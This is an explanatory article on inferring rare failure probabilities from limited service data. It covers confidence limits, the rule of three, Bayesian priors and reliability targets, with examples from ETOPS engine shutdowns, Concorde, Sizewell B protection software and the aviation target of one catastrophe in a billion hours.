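# Inferring rare failure probabilities from limited in-service exposure

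## What is being estimated, and from what evidence?

Regulators often have to judge how likely a system is to fail when it has not been in use for long and has failed seldom or never. The statistical methods are old and mostly simple, but there are few failures to count, and the count predicts future failures only under conditions that are hard to check. Aviation is a good place to study the problem because airlines log their hours carefully and regulators have written down how many hours they want to see.

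Suppose jet engines of a new type have run for a total of 100,000 hours on twin-engine airliners, and two have shut down in flight. An airline wants to fly the aircraft across an ocean, and the regulator must decide how far from land it may go. *AMC 20-6*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on long flights by twin-engine aircraft, normally calls for 100,000 hours of running and 12 months in service from a new engine. Fourteen of these airliners flying ten hours a day would accumulate those hours in a year. The shutdown rate so far is exactly 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the regulator needs to know how often the engines will shut down on future flights.

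The ETOPS rules set out when airliners, originally only twin-engine ones, may fly routes far from a diversion airport. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes them. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), they apply to a twin when its route goes more than 60 minutes' flying on one engine from an adequate airport. The limits increased as engines improved. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) traces them from 75 minutes on Caribbean routes in 1977 to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. ETOPS is useful here because permission depends on a measured in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate, the number of engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine hours, averaged over a fleet. A low enough rate allows a longer diversion time, which is the flying time to a suitable airport on one engine. The FAA can also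 shorten or withdraw the permission.

### Failures per hour and failures per demand

A failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. For an engine, the natural unit is an hour of running. Other systems, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, sit idle until they are needed. Hours of waiting provide little evidence about whether such a system will work, so engineers count demands instead of hours and estimate a probability of failure on demand. Some devices need both figures. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the example of a household fuse, which has to carry current all the time and break the circuit when the current gets too high.

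It is easy to confuse a rate per flight hour with a rate per flight. The FAA, passing on a comment from Airbus, put the probability of decompression from a fault in the pressurisation system at 3.5 in a million per flight hour, and in the same sentence restated it as 3.5 events per million flights. Both figures can be right only if the average flight lasts an hour. For ten-hour flights, the per-flight figure would be ten times too low.

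Engine hours and flight hours differ too, since a twin accumulates two engine hours for every hour it flies. In the FAA's worked example, 100 twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine hours in a year, and ten twins accumulate 73,000. A single shutdown gives the small fleet a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, while the large fleet could have seven shutdowns and still be below 0.01. Because the FAA averages over the past 12 months, that one shutdown stays in the small airline's rate for a year, even if the airline fixes the cause.

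The count of failures also needs a definition, because a stricter or looser one would give a different rate for the same year of flying. EASA counts shutdowns from take-off decision speed until touchdown, whatever the cause. It includes cases where the crew briefly cycles the start control and the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. It excludes engines that stop and immediately relight automatically, and engines that lose thrust but keep running. When the FAA proposed its own definition, Continental and United objected that some events would count against them even though the crew had not shut the engine down.

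### The Poisson and binomial models

Getting from a count to a statement about λ takes a model of how often a given rate produces a given count. For hours of use the usual choice is the Poisson model. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ over an exposure T, the expected number is λT, and the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

For demands the equivalent is the binomial model. If each of n demands fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

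P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

When p is small and n is large, the two models give almost the same answer, with np in place of λT. The distinction between them is partly a matter of convenience. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a digital controller that seems to work continuously actually reads its inputs and reacts some hundreds of times a second.

For the engine with 100,000 hours behind it, the Poisson model gives these chances:

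| True rate per 1,000 hours | Expected shutdowns | Chance of exactly two | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 18% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 27% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.063 | 6.3 | 4% | 5% |

So an engine with a true rate of 0.05, two and a half times the observed rate, would do at least as well as this engine about one time in eight. Two shutdowns would also be unsurprising for an engine whose true rate was half the observed rate.

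### What has to hold for the models to apply

These calculations assume that the failure rate λ is constant. Under the Poisson model, an engine's failure rate doesn't depend on its age. If a new engine's mean time to failure is 50,000 hours, the mean remaining time is still 50,000 hours after 1,000 hours without failure. Real engines wear, and manufacturers fix design faults, so the true rate changes as operating hours accumulate.

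Failures must also be independent, meaning that one does not make another more or less likely. A bad batch of turbine blades would break this condition by causing a cluster of shutdowns, and five of those would give less information about the whole fleet than five unrelated ones. Software can break it less obviously. The Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator, and Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that successive runs are therefore not independent.

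The mathematics uses the number of failures that occurred, but an assessor can count only those that somebody noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood ask for perfect detection, with no false alarms and allowance for failures that other failures mask.

Future use must be like past use, and this condition causes the most trouble in practice. Engineers call the mix of conditions and inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. For software, the failure probability comes from this profile. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It fails on certain inputs and works on the rest, so its failure probability is the chance that it will receive a failing input in use. If the mix of inputs changes, the probability changes too, even if the code stays the same.

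They insist that the old and new mixes of demands be identical, not just similar, and give a good example of why. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the program stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records reasonably leave out such episodes, and the customer may not know that the mode exists. If the combination turns up by chance once in 10,000 demands at the customer's plant, the program will fail at least that often, even if the supplier can show a hundred million demands without a failure.

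A condition can also go unnoticed because it never varies. In another of their cases, a developer had tried to make sure that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way, and assured the assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Presumably, GPS had been available throughout the program's recorded operation.

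Read literally, the requirement of identical use would rule out nearly all service experience, since no two years of flying are alike. Ladkin and Littlewood come close to accepting that conclusion for complex software. They discuss a client who has logs of about a hundred million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a safety-critical role, and they cannot see how anyone could show that the future inputs would match. A looser standard seems defensible for engines. Heat, load and vibration mostly cause damage gradually, so a slightly harsher route should raise the failure rate only slightly, whereas a program that has never failed can fail completely on a single input.

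A fleet's average failure rate can hide higher rates in the conditions that matter most. EASA's guidance puts the engine shutdown rate at about half the overall rate in cruise and about twice the overall rate at maximum continuous thrust, a fourfold difference. The higher rate applies when one engine of a twin has stopped and the other must carry the aircraft to safety. Rolls-Royce had reported that prolonged running at high thrust might make a Trent 1000 engine fail before the aircraft completed a diversion. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2018) restricted long-range flights by some Boeing 787s with these engines, and the limit on diversion time fell from 330 minutes to 140 (AIN, 2018). The fleet's experience of ordinary cruise, however extensive, was weak evidence about the risk of failure at high thrust.

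### Confidence limits and posterior probabilities

The last row of the table above gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.063 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, about three times the point estimate (the single best value) of 0.02. If the true rate were 0.063, two or fewer shutdowns would occur only 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they would occur even less often. The limit is therefore the highest rate that a test at the 5% level does not reject. An assessor who computes limits this way for many fleets will get a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

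The 95% describes how often the procedure would give an interval containing the true value if the sampling were repeated. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this engine's true rate is below 0.063, although people often read it that way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use the first definition in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* and treat the second, more natural reading as a mistake. Some specialists make this mistake too. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement.

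A statement of that kind is a posterior probability, and it needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the data come in. Suppose experience with other engines leaves only two possibilities, a good engine with 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a poor one with 0.05. Two shutdowns in 100,000 hours are about 2.2 times as likely with the good engine as with the poor one (18% against 8%). Given this record, an assessor who began with even odds should now give the good engine a probability of 69%, while one who began at nine to one in its favour should give it 95%, and neither has made an error.

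The two approaches give the same number if the assessor starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and in that case the 19-in-20 reading is correct. But few engineers believe all rates are equally likely for an engine. A regulator would usually rather have the posterior, since it bears directly on the decision, but somebody has to defend the prior to get it.

### One shutdown and two

When one engine shuts down, a twin flies to an airport on the other, and disaster follows only if that engine also stops before the aircraft lands. The regulator is mainly concerned with this double failure, and the record in the example contains none. For diversions of up to 180 minutes, EASA wants catastrophic loss of all thrust from independent causes to happen no more than 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour, or about once in 330 million hours. The example's 100,000 engine hours on twins are only 50,000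 flight hours, too few to expect a double failure at that rate.

Assessors therefore estimate the rate of single shutdowns, which they can observe, and use it to calculate the rate of double shutdowns. The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, so it excludes common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as an empty fuel tank, disables both. EASA acknowledges that propulsion-related accidents have come mainly from such common causes, crew errors and engines breaking apart, so even a perfect estimate of the single-shutdown rate would leave much of the risk unmeasured.

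### Approval with and without a service record

The example so far has assumed that the record exists. The service-experience method in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the airworthiness standard for these aircraft, requires the world fleet to first accumulate at least 250,000 engine hours, though the FAA may accept fewer if there are compensating factors. EASA's normal figure is 100,000 hours for a new engine and 50,000 for a derivative of an approved one. EASA justifies these figures on the grounds that modern engines have reached a stable reliability by then, which is a judgement more about maturity than statistical precision. At a true rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the FAA's minimum would yield five shutdowns on average, and EASA's figure for a new engine would yield two. Both regulators compensate for these small counts by examining each shutdown, and the manufacturer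 must list the shutdowns with their causes and propose corrections.

An aircraft can also be approved before it has carried passengers. The FAA introduced this route, known as early ETOPS, with the Boeing 777. The manufacturer has to show that the new design does not repeat the flaws of earlier ones, and put the engine and aircraft through long tests. EASA's version includes 3,000 simulated flights on a test stand with the engine's rotors deliberately out of balance, and three simulated diversions at maximum continuous thrust. Engineers then take the engine apart and inspect it. Boeing's 777-9 still had ETOPS testing ahead of it in mid-2026. Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* described the timetable for that testing as unknown.

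Such a test is a very weak measurement of λ. If each simulated flight lasted two hours, the programme would total 6,000 hours, and an engine ten times worse than the 0.02 target would have a 30% chance of completing it without a shutdown. The test provides better evidence than the hours and shutdowns alone, because the deliberate vibration makes it harsher than ordinary use and the inspection can find damage that had not yet stopped the engine. Most of the case still rests on engineering argument about the design. The FAA also allows a combined route, which requires as little as 15,000 hours of service plus most of the early-ETOPS work. At the target rate, a fleet would average about 0.3 shutdowns in that time.

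With early approval, an aircraft builds its service record while it is already flying the long routes. EASA keeps a special reporting system in place for at least the first 100,000 engine hours and warns that one serious event in that time could end the approval immediately.

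## How much can be concluded from few or no failures?

Suppose the new engine had run its 100,000 hours without a shutdown. The point estimate of its shutdown rate would be zero, which is too low, since every engine type has shutdowns eventually. But the record would still limit how high the true rate can plausibly be, because an engine that shut down often would probably have done so by now.

### The rule of three

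Under the Poisson model, the chance of seeing no failures in an exposure T is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the rate that brings this chance down to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3.0 / T

If a system with a constant shutdown rate runs for T hours without a shutdown, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/T per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 hours the limit is 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, which is too high to establish the target of 0.02. Establishing it would take 150,000 hours without a shutdown. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/T.

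The formula depends only on T, so an excellent design and a mediocre one that has been lucky get the same limit if they have the same T. To claim a rate ten times lower, an assessor needs ten times as many hours.

When there have been k failures, the limit is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) × [1 + λT + (λT)²/2! + … + (λT)^k/k!] = 0.05

This has no neat solution for λ, but tables of the chi-squared distribution contain the answer. Having k or fewer failures by time T means that failure number k + 1 comes later than T. The waiting time for that failure, multiplied by 2λ, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom (the number that sets the distribution's shape). Hence

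95% upper limit = χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) / 2T

where χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) is the value that such a variable exceeds only 5% of the time.

| Failures | Point estimate | 95% upper limit | 99% upper limit | Hours needed to support 0.02 per 1,000 hours at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/T | 4.61/T | 150,000 |
| 1 | 1/T | 4.74/T | 6.64/T | 237,000 |
| 2 | 2/T | 6.30/T | 8.41/T | 315,000 |
| 5 | 5/T | 10.51/T | 13.11/T | 526,000 |

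One shutdown raises the limit by 58%, and the fleet then needs another 87,000 hours to support the same claim. However, the ratio of the limit to the point estimate falls as failures accumulate, from 4.7 with one failure to 2.1 with five. Assessors therefore know the failure rates of unreliable things much more precisely, in proportion to their size, than those of reliable ones.

Requiring zero shutdowns can also reject good engines. An engine with half the target shutdown rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 150,000 hours without a shutdown.

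### Concorde before and after the crash

An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris on 25 July 2000, the supersonic airliner's first fatal accident in 24 years of carrying passengers. The fleet had made fewer than 80,000 take-offs and landings, according to a press article reposted online as *Aircraft Safety Statistics*. AirSafe Journal put the rate after the crash at 12.5 fatal events per million flights, which implies about 80,000 flights.

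Just before its crash, Concorde had made 80,000 flights without a fatal accident, so the 95% upper limit on its fatal accident rate was 3.0/80,000, or 37 per million flights. The rate for other modern jets was about 1.5 per million, according to *The Concorde's Uncertain Future*, an article written soon after the crash. Concorde's record was therefore compatible with a rate 25 times as high. To show at 95% confidence that it was as safe as other modern jets, the fleet would have needed two million flights without a fatal accident, which would have taken 600 years at its usual pace.

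The crash raised the point estimate from zero to 12.5 per million. In the Washington Post, Phillips (2000) wrote that Concorde had gone from the safest plane on earth to the most dangerous, statistically speaking. The upper limit less than doubled, from 37 to 59 per million. Ranking airliners' safety by upper limit would have put Concorde well below the common types both before and after the crash.

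One crash also did not prove that Concorde was less safe than other jets. A fleet with the ordinary rate of 1.5 fatal accidents per million flights has an 11% chance of at least one in 80,000 flights.

The figure of 59 assumes that the exposure was fixed in advance. If the count instead runs until the first crash, the chance of reaching at least 80,000 flights is again e^(−λT), and the limit stays at 37. In practice, people tend to calculate an aircraft's accident rate just after it has crashed, when the rate looks worst.

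The same press article compares Concorde with the Boeing 737, which had crashed 77 times. Different versions of the 737 had rates between zero and 1.25 lost aircraft per million, and the 737 fleet flew more hours in a week than the Concordes had ever flown. Because it covered so much more flying, the 737's record of 77 crashes was far better evidence of safety than Concorde's earlier record of none.

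### What a prior adds

An upper limit of 37 per million is an odd thing to report about an airliner when experience with other jets suggests one or two. A Bayesian assessor can put that experience into a prior. The usual choice for a failure rate is the gamma distribution, whose density is

b^a × λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)

where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The mean is a/b, and the two parameters behave like a number of failures, a, in an exposure, b, that the assessor has already seen. The Poisson probability of k failures is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b, so the posterior mean is (a + k)/(b + T).

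An assessor who chose a = 1 and b = 667,000 flights for Concorde would start with a mean of 1.5 fatal accidents per million flights. The mean would fall to 1.3 after 80,000 flights without a fatal accident, then double to 2.7 after the crash. For an assessor who treats all rates as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0), the mean would be 12.5 per million just before the crash and 25 after it. The first assessor treats Concorde as an ordinary jet, which is doubtful for an aircraft that flew at twice the speed of sound, and the second ignores the record of other jets.

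The choice matters most when there are no failures. Here are the 95% upper limits of the posterior for four values of a, with b small enough to neglect:

| Value of a | Limit with no failures | Limit with five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/T | 10.5/T |
| 0.5 | 1.9/T | 9.8/T |
| 0.1 | 0.58/T | 9.3/T |
| 0.01 | 0.003/T | 9.2/T |

The four assessors nearly agree after five failures. With no failures, their highest limit is almost 900 times the lowest, entirely because their priors differ.

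When no failures have been observed, a prior cannot express ignorance by having both a and b equal to zero, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The data would then count for everything, but the posterior would be proportional to e^(−λT)/λ. The area under that curve is infinite, so it yields no probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini instead use the flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 0.

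After T hours without failure, the flat prior gives the posterior density T × e^(−λT). If the assessor knew λ, the chance of surviving another t hours would be e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

When the failure-free time already observed, t, equals the further time required, T, the probability of surviving T is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have a nine-in-ten chance, it would need to have run for 9,000 hours without failing. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion. The billion-hour figure comes from aviation's target for catastrophic failures.

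The even chance of surviving another T depends partly on the prior. With b still negligible, the general formula is [T/(T + t)]^a, which gives a 71% chance of surviving another T when a = 0.5 and 93% when a = 0.1. Littlewood and Strigini call the flat prior rather unrealistic, but a moderate change in the prior doesn't support claims that go far beyond the test. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another million is 0.1% with the flat prior and 3% with a = 0.5.

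Littlewood and Strigini also ask what prior would justify a median time to failure of a million hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837 hours. With this prior, the assessor gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins, and the test raises that to 50%. They conclude that the assessor must essentially believe the claim from the start.

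That is slightly too strong. The chance after the test is almost exactly the chance before it divided by the chance of passing. An assessor who thought the program as likely as not to fail within 1,000 hours could go from 25% to 50%, but nobody should propose such doubtful software for a critical job. If the program is almost certain to pass, passing adds almost no confidence, and any more has to come from a stronger prior, which needs its own evidence.

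### Demands, hours and safety levels

If a system fails each demand with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 1% when n is 4,603. So about 4,600 failure-free demands support a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, and about 3,000 are enough at 95%. Dividing 4.61 by the number of demands approximates the 99% limit and slightly overstates it, so the error is on the cautious side.

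IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulated how much failure-free use would support the reliability figures for the levels, and Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, set the same numbers against each level by name:

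| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands at 95% (99%) | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 (46) | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (460,000) |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 (460) | below 1 in a million | 3 million (4.6 million) |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (4,600) | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million (46 million) |
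| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (46,000) | below 1 in 100 million | 300 million (460 million) |

A single machine would have to run for 34 years to collect the hours needed for SIL 1 at 95% confidence. For SIL 4, 34,000 machines would have to run for a year.

The table is dangerous because widely used software can easily reach such totals. Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers want to put in their numbers and read off a level. The client with a hundred million failure-free hours on an operating system wanted SIL 3, and had more than three times the hours required at 95% confidence. Besides the difficulty of matching past and future inputs, Ladkin objects that the failure rate is not constant, since an operating system a few microseconds from an inevitable crash is in a very different state from one that has just started up.

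He suggests treating everything from start-up to shutdown as a single trial, which makes the evidence look much smaller. If the average run lasted 1,000 hours, the hundred million hours would be only 100,000 trials, each with a long sequence of inputs that will probably never recur. Yet the standard's annex on statistical evaluation recommends the approach for operating systems in particular.

The arithmetic suits software that returns to the same starting state after each job, even if it keeps some memory within the job. A program that watches for a rapid rise in temperature has to store earlier readings, but an assessor can count the whole sequence of readings as one input. Reactor protection systems often start from a fixed state, respond to a short burst of readings and then reset. Even so, Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated to assessors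 that software met its reliability figure.

### Testing the Sizewell B protection software

At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, a computer-based primary system with about 100,000 lines of code shuts down the reactor in an emergency, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the original requirement for the primary system was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. The experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, which turned out to be enough when they re-examined the safety case for the whole plant. They had to rely on judgement because the early tests, though intensive, did not represent the demands that the reactor would make.

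Engineers later addressed that weakness with statistical testing, running the final version of the software through 5,000 simulated demands to support the figure of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*). With no failures, 5,000 demands give an upper limit of 0.92 in 1,000, just inside the target. A single failure would have raised it to 1.3 in 1,000. Littlewood's paper gives the number of demands as 46,000, which would have supported the original requirement. The smaller number seems more likely because it fits the claim and Bishop and Povyakalo give it in more than one paper.

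Simulation makes such a campaign possible. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, 5,000 real demands would take 5,000 years. Engineers can run the tests much faster because the system resets after each shutdown, provided its response does not depend on how long it has been waiting. Judging the results is also fairly easy, since every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown.

Choosing the emergencies is harder, because a pump failure, a loss of coolant and a control-rod fault each change the reactor's temperature, pressure and neutron flux differently. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that the test signals must follow the operational profile, not just be signals the plant could have produced.

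*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example of how much a wrong assumption about the mix of demands can matter. In it, 3,000 failure-free tests are divided among five kinds of demand, with only six tests of the rarest kind because it was expected to make up 0.2% of demands. The 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per demand is 1 in 1,000. If the rare kind actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the limit rises to 40 in 1,000, because six successes rule out only failure probabilities above 39% for that kind, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. An extra 300 tests of the rare kind would lower the limit to 2.2 in 1,000, so an assessor who is unsure of the mix can guard against much of this error with 10% more testing.

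The Sizewell B tests also used only one of the system's four sets of hardware, although the full system shuts the reactor down when two sets vote to do so, according to *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022). Testing one set is sufficient for software faults if all four run the same software, because they then have the same faults, but it gives no direct evidence about the voting.

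Campaigns of this kind are still run, and they still find faults. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes several at EDF Energy, the company that runs Sizewell B. One tested a detector that must raise an alarm when the strain on a component changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, the device missed some changes just beyond the threshold. It turned out that the device rounded a time setting to the nearest five seconds, which was not documented. The engineers changed the settings and ran a fresh set of tests, which produced no failures.

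Starting again from zero is right, because the earlier successes belonged to a different configuration. But it gives a bad device another chance to pass. A device with a 5% chance of passing one campaign has a nearly 10% chance of passing at least one of two. Repeated testing can also be expensive and slow. Another EDF campaign, on relays that protect motors, cost £50,000–70,000 and took about two years, including some delay from Covid restrictions, to show a failure probability below 1 in 100.

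Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) strongly recommends statistical testing, but only to support a safety case that rests mainly on how engineers built and checked the software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats 1 in 10,000 per demand as the lowest failure probability that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Demonstrating that probability at 99% confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands. When EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests for the protection system of the UK EPR, a newer reactor design, ONR replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000.

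Some requirements are far beyond either number. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, reports a required failure probability of 1 in a billion per demand for the UK EPR's protection system, compared with 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B's. The Sizewell figure is presumably for the primary and backup systems together. Testing the EPR requirement directly at 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free demands, or nearly 9,000 years of one-minute tests run one after another.

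Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a limit on how low a failure probability testing can support, though other authors often credit them with a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They calculated how much failure-free operation each claim needs and left readers to judge whether that much was practical. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, so engineers can simulate far more demands than they could in 1993. But the assessor also has to trust the equipment that generates the tests and the program that checks the results. If there is a 2% chance that the checking program misses the failures that matter, no number of passed tests can by itself justify 99% confidence.

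## Can a target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours be shown by experience?

Aviation regulators set their strictest numerical target for catastrophic failure conditions, which are system failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each must have an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. In words, the manufacturer must show that the failure is not expected to happen during the entire service life of all aircraft of the type.

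### Where the number came from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular better known as AC 25.1309-1B, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of these, which left one per ten million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check it against that total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

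10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA took over this approach in 1982, and the values have not changed since.

Only the first factor came from accident records, and accounts of it differ. According to the aviation magazine Vertical, there were about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, so systems caused four per ten million, and regulators set the target at one per ten million to improve on that. The accident rates in the two accounts differ by a factor of four, but the target is the same, which suggests that the regulators were mostly looking for a sensible round number.

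The later steps are more arbitrary. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 failure conditions were a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300 conditions that each just met the target would have three times the intended total risk. Every condition also gets the same target, regardless of how hard the failure is to prevent. The FAA also accepts a calculated value up to three times the target as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

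Even if every failure condition meets the target, a large fleet is likely to have some crashes. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate 90 million hours. Any one condition would have a 9% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 of them would together cause nine catastrophes on average.

### How much flying it would take

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion flight hours without the failure. The same fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies three million hours a year, so this would take 1,000 years. Showing that the total rate across all systems is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour would take ten years.

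Real fleets can be larger, but not by enough. Boeing built over 7,000 of the 737 Next Generation, the version before the 737 MAX, according to AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737?* If all of them flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take 143 years to reach three billion hours. Combining different designs does not provide enough hours either. The FAA's congressional testimony *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) counted over 90 million US airline flights in ten years, with one passenger death. At two hours each, those flights would total 180 million hours, or 6% of the requirement.

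Experience can, however, test the total for all systems. AirlineRatings puts the Next Generation's losses at 0.18 aircraft per million flights. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, that is about 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is below the 10⁻⁷ allowed for all systems even though it includes crashes from every cause. A large fleet's record can therefore show that its systems as a whole are about as safe as the British regulators intended, but not that each failure condition stays within its share. A single condition could account for most of the 10⁻⁷ while the total still looked acceptable.

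It is much easier to show that a condition misses the target. A failure with a true rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has only a 0.1% chance of happening in a fleet's first million hours, so if it does happen, the assessor has good reason to doubt the calculation.

### How manufacturers show compliance

Since flying cannot provide the evidence, manufacturers calculate the probability from the design. Engineers first list the ways in which each function of the aircraft could fail and classify each failure by its effect, which determines how often it may happen:

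| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

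For a catastrophic condition, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with that condition and branches down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities within each combination and add the results.

The FAA's worked example has seven combinations on a flight of 2.5 hours. In one of them, a part that fails once in ten million hours breaks while a second part is already broken. The second part fails four times in a million hours and can stay broken unnoticed for 1,000 hours:

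(10⁻⁷ × 2.5) × (4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) = 10⁻⁹ per flight

All seven combinations add up to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is just within the target. Service experience can support the rates used in this calculation. About 750,000 hours without a failure would establish the second part's rate at 95% confidence, and a part used on many aircraft can accumulate those hours quickly. Engineers can then multiply the rates they can measure to estimate one that is too low to measure directly.

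The design in the example still does not comply, because it breaks a rule that took effect in September 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) covers pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the other failure may not occur more than about once in 100,000 hours. In the example, one pair has a 4 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is present, and another pair exceeds the second limit. Previously, the FAA's regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that could fly for long periods one failure away from disaster. The new limits are much easier to check than the main target, since 300,000 failure-free hours can support a rate of one in 100,000.

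Hidden failures also complicate the definition of the probability. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* gives the example of a hidden fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights with the fault present, but if they find it after 10,000, the fleet makes 70,000, although the fault arises no more often. To account for this, the FAA's draft circular averaged the probability over all flights, as EASA does. MathPages argues that the published version cannot be calculated, because its formula depends on the number of a particular flight and does not specify which. Manufacturers can still propose the older formula, because the circular's method is not mandatory.

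The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that two channels of a control system each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if one in 100 of a channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target. To meet the target, no more than about one failure in 10,000 can have a shared cause. Demonstrating that from service would require 30,000 channel failures, none with a shared cause, which would take three billion hours to collect.

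The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the calculation alone. It forbids any single failure that would be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, and it treats a group of failures as a single one unless the manufacturer shows they are independent. Engineers look for power supplies that several channels share, pipes that could leak onto more than one channel, and maintenance errors that a mechanic could repeat. The FAA makes an exception for a failure that any knowledgeable person would agree would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for the exception.

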